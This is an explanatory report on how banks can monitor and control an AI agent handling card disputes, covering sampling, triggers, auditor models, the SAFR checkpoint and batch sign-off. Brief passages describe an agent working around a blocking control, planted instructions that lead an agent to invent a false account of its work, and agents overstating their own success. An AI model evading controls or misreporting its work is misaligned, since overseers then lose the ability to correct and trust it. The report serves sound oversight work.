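In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate on the whole desk. The bank still has to allow for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, an observed rate of 0.8% suggests a true rate of 1%.

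A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and draws at random from each. Suppose 1,000 of the desk's 5,000 daily decisions are refusals, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewing 50 refusals and 50 credits a day would raise the share of refusals sampled from 2% to 5%. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see would then catch the misread rule after an average of 25 wrong refusals instead of 63, with no extra work. But a fault that repeats among the credits would produce an average of 100 wrong cases before its first catch.

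The bank has to weight the results from such a sample. Over 20 days, perfect reviewers would find about 30 errors among 1,000 refusals and five among 1,000 credits. Combining the two groups gives an error rate of 1.75%, which is too high because refusals make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the desk's work. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the work gives the correct rate, 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

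*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested stratified sampling on language models' answers to exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. Most of the models were overconfident, but this didn't spoil the estimates, because stated confidence was used only to group the answers. In simulations with 200 human checks, the estimate of one model's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received more checks. When every group received the same number, it was off by 4.6 points, because tiny groups received checks that would have been more useful in large ones.

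In a risk-weighted sample, cases that look riskier have a higher chance of selection, and the bank weights each error by the inverse of that chance. An error in a case with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 errors, and one in a case with a 50% chance counts as two. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) recommends combining these weights with stratification when errors are rare. In a test on an image classifier that got 1% of its cases wrong, 100 checks chosen this way gave an estimate with about a ninth of the squared error of a simple random sample. Poor weights can make the estimate less accurate. On a breast cancer dataset, risk weighting without stratification did slightly worse than random selection.

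On the dispute desk, a risk score based on the agent's confidence could easily give the late-parcel refusals a low chance of selection, because the dates are clear and nothing in the case would lower the agent's confidence in its arithmetic. Choi and colleagues likewise warn that concentrating on low-confidence answers can underrepresent confident errors. Every case therefore needs a known chance of selection above zero. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, ensure this by sending low-confidence decisions to a person and spot-checking the rest at a fixed rate. Their mathematical guarantees assume that the person is always right, which a bank should not assume.

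Complaints can lead reviewers to faults, but reviewers can't estimate the overall error rate from a sample triggered by complaints. Such a sample includes only errors that customers noticed and reported, and a customer who received $81 instead of $18 may keep quiet. Drug safety specialists have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

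The OCC applies the same restriction to any sample chosen by judgment. In one example, examiners pick 24 of 100 loans, including all four of the riskiest, and find that those four and one other have the wrong accounting status. They may report the five errors but must not infer that 21% of the 100 loans are wrong. A bank can still use complaints and risk scores to choose some cases if it keeps a separate random sample for the estimate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends a similar mixture, in which auditors choose many cases themselves but take some at random or by stratified sampling to track trends.

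### Checks that cover every transaction

Automated reconciliation, in which software compares records that should agree, doesn't need a sample because it can cover all 5,000 cases every day. On the dispute desk, it could match each credit in the agent's files with a posting in the bank's ledger, and each letter with the decision on the dispute. This would reveal credits that never posted or posted twice, and refusals that went out with the wrong letter. Citigroup caught its $81 trillion credit this way.

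Reconciliation can't find an error if all the records agree. If the agent wrongly refuses a late-parcel claim, the file contains a refusal, the ledger contains no credit and the customer has a refusal letter. If the agent reads an $18 receipt as $81, the file and the ledger both contain $81. The software would need a third record, such as the original card charge, to find that error.

A bank can also automate checks of rules that don't require interpretation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval, which software can check from the agent's records. It contrasts this with a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, which is harder to check because someone has to interpret what the agent wrote. Counting days doesn't require interpretation, so once the bank knows the correct starting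 date, software can recount the days for every refusal.

A second language model could read every case and judge whether the agent got it right. The bank would still need people to measure how often this judge is wrong, which can take more work than the judge saves. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to text questions. Even under ideal assumptions, only six pairings reduced the number of human checks needed to estimate accuracy. In a second test, with questions that included images, none did.

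A judge can be right most of the time and still not help much in estimating the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but an estimate based on its judgments would need four times as many human checks as direct sampling. On the dispute desk, a judge that approved everything would be right 99% of the time but would catch no errors. A better judge could still help reviewers choose which cases to open, even if the bank didn't use it to estimate the error rate.

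### What a later reviewer needs to see

A person who reopens a dispute a month later depends on what the software recorded at the time. Nian and colleagues argue that reviewers need evidence showing what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the record since.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. If the file contains the purchase date and the claim date but not the promised delivery date, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent was right to refuse a late-parcel claim. She should mark the case as undecidable, because marking it as correct would lead the bank to underestimate its error rate.

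The context a reviewer needs includes failed attempts. Suppose a control blocks the agent's first proposal, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the revised proposal. If the bank keeps only the approved proposal, a later reviewer can't tell whether the agent fixed a mistake or worked around the control. To establish responsibility, the reviewer also needs to know which version of the agent ran, which tools it used and who approved the action.

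Software can protect the record by putting a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so that a later change breaks the chain, and by adding a signature that outsiders can check. This need not slow the agent down much. When researchers tested a tool they had built, checking each action against the rules and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They have not yet demonstrated a complete audit on a working system. They also acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with privacy rules that require organizations to keep as little personal data as possible.

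The bank should also document the sample. The OCC wants examiners to describe the population, the confidence level and the method of random selection clearly enough for someone else to repeat the draw. It tells them to save a spreadsheet's random numbers as a PDF immediately, because the spreadsheet generates new ones each time it opens.

Complete records can still be hard to use if the reasons for a decision are scattered across a long log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups log entries by activity and links each one to its source. In one of three experiments, AI models examined software that passed all its existing tests but no longer worked as documented. The misread rule is a similar fault, because the agent completes every step without a visible failure. In most comparisons across the three experiments, the method helped the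 models identify important decisions and find the evidence for them.

The work concerned AI monitors and software projects, so it doesn't show how much the method would raise a dispute reviewer's catch rate. A bank could apply the idea by linking the word "late" in a refusal to the date the agent counted from, and that date to the passage in the manual the agent relied on. The reviewer could then check the passage against the original rule without reading the whole log.

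## Can people review only the cases that look unusual?

Reviewing only the unusual cases works if the errors are among them. Under exception-only escalation, software checks each proposed action against a set of triggers and holds an action for human review only if it matches one.

Suppose triggers flag 250 of the 5,000 cases the invented dispute desk handles in a day, including 24 of the 40 isolated errors (60%). They flag none of the ten late-parcel refusals, because the agent is confident in the rule it has misread. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the flagged cases, they stop about 19 of the day's 50 errors. The other 31 go out, including all ten refusals.

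This is still an efficient use of reviewers. A random sample of 250 cases would contain two or three errors. Blocking approval with the same catch rate would stop 40 errors, but it would take 20 times as many reviews. The catch rate might be higher for flagged cases, since almost one in ten is wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall, and people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common.

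### How many cases to flag

Recall and precision measure how well the triggers work. Recall is the share of all errors that the triggers flag, here 24 of 50, or 48%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are wrong, here 24 of 250, or 9.6%. A bank can usually raise one only by lowering the other. If it flags more cases, it finds more errors, but the added cases are less likely to be wrong.

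The following table shows the trade-off with invented figures and a catch rate of 80%. The bank flags the cases where the agent is least confident.

| Cases flagged a day | Wrong cases among them | Recall | Precision | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| 250 | 24 | 48% | 9.6% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 68% | 3.4% | 27 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100% | 1% | 40 |

Going from 250 flags to 1,000 takes 750 more reviews a day and stops eight more errors. The late-parcel refusals appear only in the last row, when the bank reviews everything.

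### Rules, requests and anomalies

A fixed rule sends a case to a person based on its value, the type of customer or the type of action. Banks already limit what employees may do alone. Tan (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* that the former head of Singapore's central bank asked why an AI agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager.

A value limit picks out cases in which an error would be expensive, but not necessarily those in which one is likely. If an agent reads $18 as $81, the amount is still well below a $500 limit. Several small actions can also add up to a large one, a problem that *Agentic Accountability* calls "tier laundering". Three $200 credits to the same customer are each below the $500 limit but total $600, so the software has to apply the limit to the total as well.

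Rules about the type of action can catch confident errors because they ignore the agent's confidence. Suppose again that 1,000 of the desk's daily decisions are refusals and contain 30 of the 50 errors, including the ten late-parcel refusals. If the bank holds every refusal, reviewers who know the correct rule and catch 80% of errors will stop 24 a day, eight of them late-parcel refusals. Holding the 1,000 least confident cases instead would stop 27 errors, but holding the refusals is probably better because the misread rule could otherwise go on harming customers for months.

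A bank can also combine fixed rules with a score. SwiftCase sells software that answers routine emails when the scores on eleven measures are good. According to SwiftCase's *The email the AI answers on its own* (2026), a person always handles complaints, critically urgent messages, messages with a negative tone and any type of email the business has marked for review, whatever the score. A wrong reply to a complaint would do too much harm, even though the software may understand the complaint. On a dispute desk, the rule about tone would flag messages from many customers who are merely annoyed about a charge, and it would miss a polite message from a customer whose claim the agent had misread.

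Customers can ask for a person to review their case themselves. This helps when a case has a complication that doesn't fit the form, but before execution customers haven't seen the agent's decision, so they can't know whether it is wrong.

An anomaly score measures how far a case or the agent's behavior differs from normal. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes monitoring systems that flag anomalies while an agent works, then stop it or call a person. On the dispute desk, such a system could flag an agent that opens 40 customer records for one claim, or a credit far larger than the shop's usual prices. It would also flag many correct cases when customers' habits change, for example before Christmas.

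Repeated errors are harder to catch with anomaly scores. If the agent has wrongly refused ten missing-parcel claims a day as late since the bank began collecting data, the software treats those refusals as normal. Comparing daily totals may work better. If clerks used to refuse five such claims a day as late and the agent refuses 15, the increase could be visible within days, even though each refusal looks ordinary.

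### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

A bank can ask the agent how likely it is to be right and send the least certain cases to a person. This works if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. That is different from being well calibrated, which means that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the dispute desk, an agent that was right in 99% of cases and said 99% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help the bank choose which cases to review. An agent that was always 20 points too confident would be poorly calibrated but could still rank the cases correctly.

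Agents have been poor at judging their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs. A bank might therefore learn more by asking an agent to find what is wrong with a refusal than by asking how sure it is.

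Long tasks make overconfidence worse because errors accumulate. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each of six steps right has only a 94% chance of getting all six right. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) therefore estimate confidence from signals across the agent's whole record of work. Their method improved calibration and also worked on kinds of tasks they had not trained it on.

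Training can improve an agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome of a task in a simulated household. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

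That limitation matters for isolated errors. An agent might learn that disputes involving several purchases from one shop are difficult, yet not notice that it has confused two purchases in a particular case. The training also needs correctly labeled outcomes. If a bank counted every refusal that drew no complaint as a success, it would teach the agent to be more confident in its late-parcel refusals.

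### Checks that need no judgment

Ordinary software can identify some errors exactly, without a score or a reviewer. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) tested whether language models' investment orders obeyed a fixed set of rules. The software checked, among other things, whether the orders exceeded the available cash, included a forbidden share, cost more in fees than necessary or relied on a fact that wasn't in the data.

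In one scenario, a customer has $900 to invest, and the broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. One $900 order costs $2.50, while two $450 orders cost $5. A check can reject the split without evaluating whether the shares are a good investment.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without tools on 24 deliberately difficult scenarios, three times each. With a basic prompt, 60% of GPT-5.5's answers and 53% of Opus 4.8's were valid. GPT-5.5's invalid answers all had arithmetic errors, while Opus 4.8 often gave no amounts. Explaining the rules in words made almost no difference, with 58% of GPT-5.5's answers and 57% of Opus 4.8's valid. Supplying the finished fee calculations raised the shares to 100% and 99%.

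Most of this gain came from preventing errors, since the models no longer had to do the arithmetic. An agent with a calculator might have done better from the start. A bank can use ordinary software to supply the calculation before the agent decides and to reject an invalid action afterwards. On the dispute desk, the software could compare each proposed credit with the original card charge and send an $81 credit for an $18 purchase back to the agent. If half of the 40 isolated errors were misread amounts, this would remove 20 errors a day without a reviewer.

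An exact check can still enforce the wrong rule. If a programmer takes the late-parcel rule from the same badly worded manual the agent used, the software will also count from the purchase date and confirm all ten wrong refusals.

Agreement with another system is a weaker test. Barbieri and colleagues built an artificial adviser that chose almost the same shares as their reference system but split its orders badly. Its agreement rate was 94%, the highest of the five advisers they compared, but 42% of its answers chose the same shares as the reference and still broke a rule. A bank that ran two agents and escalated only their disagreements could miss such errors if it compared the decisions but not the amounts.

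### A second model as auditor

A second language model can look for errors that no simple rule describes, but its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. In the earlier example, the agent correctly refused a credit and then picked the letter that announces one. The letter itself is harmless, and thousands of customers should receive it, so the second model can catch the error only if it is also given the refusal.

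*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 pairs of workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but earlier steps make it acceptable in one and a violation in the other. In one example, an agent submits a form to a marketing partner. The form contains only totals in one workflow but combines customers' identities with their purchases in the other. A model given only the final action detected 9% of the violations. A model that was also given the earlier steps, and had to work out the state of the workflow from them, detected 96%.

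The researchers also tested several existing kinds of safeguard. The table shows the share of violations that each failed to stop.

| Safeguard | Short tasks with visible violations | Violations that depend on earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 50% | 100% |
| Rules for each step | 13% | 100% |
| Rules for the sequence of steps | 17% | 92% |
| A model judging the action | 10% | 67% |
| GuardAgent, a model reasoning about the sequence | 8% | 39% |

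The gap exists partly because Cong and colleagues wrote the second group of cases so that the final action would look harmless. Still, the results suggest that a bank should give its auditor the whole case.

Each audit cost an estimated $0.0028 per action and took a median of 0.43 seconds, with 95% taking no more than 1.9 seconds. One audit for each of the 5,000 disputes would cost $14 a day. Auditing the credit or refusal, the letter and the file update separately would cost $42 a day. Cong and colleagues suggest auditing actions with outside effects before execution and checking lower-risk internal ones later or by sampling, but a dispute desk could afford to audit every action.

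Reviewing the cases the auditor flags would cost more. It wrongly flagged 6% of the acceptable workflows in the main test and 2.5% in a trial on the records of a working marketing agent. At those rates, it would wrongly flag between 124 and 297 of the desk's 4,950 correct cases a day. If it also flagged 96% of the errors, it would be a much better trigger for review than the agent's confidence in the example above. But the auditor was given the correct policies in the test. If it were given the bank's misleading manual instead, it would have no basis for flagging a late-parcel refusal.

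The trial on the marketing agent took place after the fact, so it doesn't show how the auditor would perform while blocking live actions.

### Singapore's checkpoint before execution

On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design that combines several of these triggers. MAS produced the white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), with banks and technology companies. Eight industry members helped write it, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to Boksic (2026) in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*.

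SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. As Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains, the agent first submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The software confirms the agent's identity against a register. It then compares the action with the bank's rulebook, which can include laws, internal policies, product rules and the customer's own instructions, and chooses one of four outcomes:

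- Deny: the action does not execute.
- Escalate: a person reviews it.
- Auto-execute: it goes ahead.
- Observe: it goes ahead, but the software flags it for monitoring.

Five factors influence which cases a person reviews: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly the action could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or unusual. Each bank sets its own thresholds. Refusing a $40 claim for a late parcel could easily trigger none of them, since the sum is small, the bank can still pay later and the case looks routine. A person would review it only if the bank decided that refusing a customer's claim was serious in itself.

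In a passage that Boksic quotes, the white paper criticizes the usual method of escalation, "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", for having no deadline and no audit record. Under SAFR, the log has to contain the agent's submission, the authority it acted under, the rules the software applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and the time each stage took. Nobody should be able to change an entry without leaving a trace. A bank could use the times to see how long its escalated cases wait, and the record of which rules were applied to find other customers affected by a fault.

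The agent's submission may be false. The white paper warns that an attacker could plant instructions that make an agent invent a consistent account of its work. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. A bank can have the agent write the record, or it can put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept the agent's requests. The gateway is less exposed to false accounts because it lets the bank compare the agent's account with its actual requests. Boksic recommends an independent record of these requests, though his employer, Treblle, sells software that makes one.

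SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that checkpoints of this kind enforce limits that nobody outside the bank can inspect, and proposes that banks also publish what an agent may do and how well they have tested those limits. Companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client communications, but the published accounts of these uses don't include error rates.

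### Should automated safeguards replace most human review?

SAFR, as quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, calls the traditional review of every action "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of AI agents. *Illusion of Control* uses disasters in automated trading, including the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital and the 2010 "flash crash" in US markets, to argue that people think too slowly to supervise such systems and that relying on them to do so creates a false sense of safety. The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers, limits that the bank approves in advance, and agents that monitor themselves, with only "genuinely ambiguous" cases going to a person.

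Much of the evidence supports the first two measures. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and at Citigroup a hard block worked where pop-up warnings failed. The argument about speed is weaker for card disputes, because a customer will not notice if a reviewer takes four minutes. At that pace, about 42 reviewers working eight hours a day could get through 5,000 cases daily, which is expensive but possible.

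Self-monitoring is the weak part of the proposal. A case reaches a person only if the agent or another safeguard recognizes it as ambiguous, and an agent that has misread the rule won't see the late-parcel refusals as ambiguous. Better calibration might not help, because an agent can be right 99% of the time overall, report 99% confidence and still be wrong in every case of one particular kind.

The bank can cover part of this gap by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. On the dispute desk, the 4,750 unflagged cases contain 26 errors a day: 16 isolated errors and the ten wrong late-parcel refusals. If reviewers check 100 of these cases a day, they will catch an error only about every other day. They will find the first late-parcel refusal after an average of 59 have been made, which takes about six days. Without the random checks, they would never find it. The desk now needs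 350 reviews a day, only 7% of the number blocking approval would require.

The bank can also use random checks to measure how good its triggers are. Reviewers find 19 errors a day in the flagged cases, but those cases alone don't show how many errors the triggers miss. After 20 days, reviewers will have checked 2,000 unflagged cases and found about nine errors. Allowing for the catch rate, this suggests around 27 unflagged errors a day, with a plausible range of 12 to 51. The bank can then estimate that its triggers flag between a third and two thirds of all errors, which is rough but precise enough to rule out that they catch nearly everything.

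Reviewers should not know which cases the bank chose at random, because they may check those cases less carefully. The bank should also use the random cases when it adjusts its triggers. If it learns only from flagged cases, it will improve only at finding the kinds of errors it already catches.

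## What is gained and lost when one person signs off a whole batch?

On the invented dispute desk, a supervisor who signs off the day's work in 20 batches of 250 cases makes 20 decisions instead of 5,000. She can't read all 250 files in each one, so she relies mostly on figures for the whole batch. These can reveal errors that look normal in a single file, but they do little to help her catch a wrong decision when the amount is plausible.

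### Counts, totals and duplicates

American companies send wages and bill payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that handles payments in batches. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, explains in its *ACH File Overview* that payments can share a batch only if they have the same sender, description (such as "salary") and payment date. Each batch ends with a control record that gives the number of entries, their total value and a hash total, a sum with no financial meaning. East West Bank's rules for customers' files, *businessBridge Direct ACH Import NACHA File Format* (2026), base the hash on the first eight digits of each receiving bank's routing number.

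The bank recalculates the three figures and compares them with the control record. A difference usually means that an entry is missing or has a changed amount or destination bank. But the figures stay the same if someone swaps the amounts of two payments, or replaces an account number with another at the same bank. They also match if the agent misread a receipt before it prepared the file.

A bank can check other batches in a similar way. For fee refunds, it can compare their number and total amount with the list of approved refunds, and confirm that no refund exceeds the fee the customer paid. For letters, it can check that the number of each type matches the number of corresponding decisions. If a batch has 50 refusals and 49 refusal letters, at least one refused customer will get the wrong letter or none.

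Duplicates need a separate check. East West Bank rejects a file as a duplicate only if it matches an earlier one character for character, which stops a customer from uploading the same file twice. But each file begins with the date and time it was created, so if the customer's software generates the same payroll again ten minutes later, the new file differs by a few characters and passes. A stricter check would compare the payments themselves, including what each one is for, since an employee's March and April wages may be identical. On the dispute desk, two $18 credits to one customer are duplicates if they concern the same purchase, but proper if she disputed two separate purchases.

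The OCC's *Automated Clearing House Activities* (2006) covers files of payments that another company sends to the network on a bank's behalf. If a file exceeds a dollar limit, the bank should either approve it as an exception or hold it until the next business day. If the company corrects a file, the bank should authorize the new totals, and the network's operator should delete the file if the bank doesn't. Under this guidance, payments wait when a manager is busy or absent instead of going out by default.

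US examiners' *Examination Procedures* also cover whether different people prepare, adjust and reconcile the payments, and whether staff reconcile each outgoing batch before they merge it with others. After a merge, a shortfall in one batch can cancel out an excess in another.

### Patterns across many cases

Some errors are visible only when someone looks at many cases together. *Examination Procedures* lists many card sales for the same amount in one batch as a possible sign of fraud or money laundering, though each sale might look ordinary on its own.

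The supervisor can also compare a batch with earlier ones. The dispute agent refuses about 50 claims in an average batch of 250, and chance typically moves that number by about six. If a faulty update made the agent refuse 100, she would notice at once. A reviewer who read the refusals one by one might miss the fault, because each refusal could seem well argued.

Smaller shifts are easy to miss. The misread rule adds 10 wrong refusals a day, or one in every two batches, too few for the supervisor to distinguish from chance. She needs the daily total of late-parcel refusals, which has risen from five to 15, to see the change.

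A misread receipt is very hard to spot at any level. In a batch of 200 credits worth $16,000, entering an $18 credit as $81 adds 0.4% to the total.

### Santander's Christmas payments

On Christmas morning in 2021, Santander's British bank paid out £130 million by mistake. It had repeated 75,000 payments from about 2,000 business customers, according to RTÉ's *Santander UK hands out £130m in Christmas Day error*. The recipients included the businesses' employees and suppliers. *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) attributes the error to a scheduling issue.

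A reviewer who checked these payments one at a time would have had little reason to stop any of them. They repeated genuine customer payments, and the average amount, £1,700, was unremarkable. Checking counts and totals might not have helped, since a complete copy of a correct batch matches its own control record. To catch the duplicates, a person or program had to compare the payments with those the bank had already sent.

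The second payments came from Santander's own reserves, so £130 million left the bank without matching withdrawals from customers' accounts. If the bank had compared the outgoing payments with the money collected for them before release, it would have seen the gap. Santander publicly blamed a "technical issue" but did not say which checks it had or why they failed.

The radio station LBC warned that the money might be hard to recover because some recipients had accounts at rival banks, which Santander had asked to retrieve it. Harty reported that six days after the error, Santander said the recovery was working effectively but declined to say how much it had got back.

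Duplicates can also come from other banks. Moyo (2026), in *FNB blames third-party bank for duplicate transactions*, reports that duplicate card transactions from another bank's settlement file appeared on customers' accounts at South Africa's First National Bank over several days. The case came to light in November. A bank therefore has reason to check the batches it receives, as well as its own, for duplicates.

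### Inspecting a sample before release

Acceptance sampling adds human review of a random sample to these checks. The bank holds the batch during the review and releases it only if the sample passes. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a plan by the sample size, n, and the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass, c.

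Suppose reviewers inspect 50 cases, recognize 80% of the errors they see, and hold the batch if they find even one (n = 50, c = 0). If a fault affects 1% of cases, each inspection has a 0.8% chance of finding it. The reviewers then have about a 33% chance of noticing the fault (1 − 0.992^50, the same formula as for sampling after execution). If the fault affects 5% of cases, the chance is about 87% (1 − 0.96^50).

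The bank can also tolerate one error in the sample (c = 1) and hold the batch only if reviewers find two or more:

| Share of cases that are wrong | Chance of holding the batch, c = 0 | Chance of holding the batch, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 33% | 6% |
| 5% | 87% | 60% |
| 10% | 98% | 92% |

The dispute agent gets 1% of its cases wrong on a normal day, so the stricter plan would hold a third of all ordinary batches. Tolerating one error would reduce the share held to 6%, but a batch with five times the usual number of errors would then pass 40% of the time.

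Acceptance sampling is worth the effort mainly when some batches are much worse than others. Suppose the bank treats each day's 5,000 cases as one batch, and reviewers read all of it whenever they find an error in the sample. With a steady error rate of 1%, they would read about 1,700 cases a day on average and stop about 13 errors. They could stop just as many by reading 1,700 random cases every day, because at a steady rate, an error in the sample doesn't make errors in the rest of the batch more likely. But if a faulty update raised the error rate to 5% one day, reviewers would probably find an error in the sample and hold the batch, and could then catch 200 of the 250 errors before any customer was affected.

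The bank also needs a rule for batches that fail. If the supervisor corrects the one error and releases the rest, she ignores the sign that the rest may contain more errors. If she draws a second sample and releases the batch when that one passes, a batch with 5% errors gets through 24% of the time instead of 13%.

How the bank groups its cases can matter more than how many it inspects. Reviewers who inspect 50 cases in a mixed batch have only an 8% chance of finding a wrong late-parcel refusal. Ten of the day's 15 late-parcel refusals are wrong. If the bank puts those 15 in their own batch, reviewers who know the correct rule have a 91% chance of catching an error by reading just three.

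### Robo-signing

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court before it could foreclose, or take the home of a borrower who had stopped paying. Judges often decided without a trial, relying on an affidavit in which a bank employee swore from personal knowledge that the borrower owed the money. After the housing crash, there were so many foreclosures that employees signed affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

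A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, according to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG). HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found that some Wells Fargo employees signed up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over an eight-hour day. Most signers checked only that their own name was right.

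Each foreclosure affidavit had its own signature, so formally a person approved every case, but bank employees released the documents in stacks, without even the counts and comparisons that a payment file gets. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) examined 14 mortgage companies, which handled between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosures a month. It found that all of them had weak quality control and most had too few staff to check documents properly.

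Where affidavits gave the wrong amount, the difference was typically less than $500, and nearly half of these errors went against the borrower. Checking batch totals would have been a poor way to catch these errors, because they were small compared with a mortgage and partly canceled each other out. Someone had to compare each affidavit, or at least a sample, with the bank's records.

The borrowers in the files that examiners read were seriously behind on their payments, and only a few of the foreclosures should have stopped, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. That may help explain why the practice of signing without reading lasted. An employee who did it was usually swearing to a debt that existed, much as a supervisor who releases the dispute agent's work unread is right 99% of the time.

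Signing affidavits without checking the evidence still cost the banks a great deal. HUD OIG (2012) recounts that Bank of America said it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, although it had found no problems. In February 2012, federal and state authorities announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers. The settlement required signers to review the evidence themselves. Regulators also ordered reviews of past foreclosures.

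A bank can avoid this failure by having the supervisor sign only for the work that was done. She can truthfully sign that the totals agree, that the software found no duplicates and that 50 inspected cases contained no errors. If the bank has her sign that she reviewed all 250 cases, it is asking her to robo-sign.

### How large should a batch be?

To find out how many people proper checking would take, a manager at Wells Fargo began a two-week trial in which she and her staff read and verified affidavits before signing them. Within days, the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed it and told her to stop, HUD OIG reports. The bank's deadlines left little time for reading. In March 2008, it cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two, and employees had to sign by noon the affidavits they received at 9 a.m.

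A bank that inspects samples can choose a batch size to fit its staff. The following illustrative figures assume that the desk's 5,000 cases arrive evenly over ten hours, and that reviewers inspect 50 cases from each batch, spending four minutes on each.

| Cases in a batch | Inspections a day | Staff hours a day | Average wait for the batch to fill | Cases in one mistaken release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
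| 250 | 1,000 | 67 | 15 minutes | 250 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 17 | 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 3 | 5 hours | 5,000 |

The inspection adds 20 minutes to the wait if ten reviewers share it. The bank could save time on small batches by inspecting fewer cases from each, but if reviewers inspected ten cases, they would notice a fault that affects 5% of cases only a third of the time.

A passed sample is also less reassuring when the batch is large. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies a similar problem in AI-generated documents, where people can check only a fixed number of claims however many the document contains. If reviewers who catch 80% of errors find none in a sample of 50 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% for the error rate. At that limit, there could be up to about 19 wrong cases in a batch of 250, and up to 375 in a batch of 5,000.

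How large a mistake the bank can accept depends on whether it can get the money back. The OCC's *Payment Systems* warns that real-time payments are irrevocable and that banks may lose money they can't recover, so it makes sense to release these in small batches with a firm dollar limit. Because the bank can still reverse provisional credits, they can go in larger batches, as long as each batch fills in time to meet the cut-off.

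## At which step of a long task should the agent stop for a check?

An agent should usually stop just before the first action the bank can't undo. Earlier stops are worth adding when the agent often makes mistakes and takes a long time to redo its work.

### How errors build up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error spoils the task, it completes t steps correctly with probability p^t. At 90% accuracy per step, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves this formula for the number of steps and finds that an agent can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls to s. That chance falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

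The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, which researchers dispute. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and found that accuracy per step fell over time, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before they answer largely avoided this effect. But Toby Ord, who had proposed a constant failure rate, concluded in 2026 that the rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison of different tasks can't show this, because if agents fail hard tasks early, the tasks still running later are the easier ones. A bank can learn more by running the same task many times and recording where the first error occurs.

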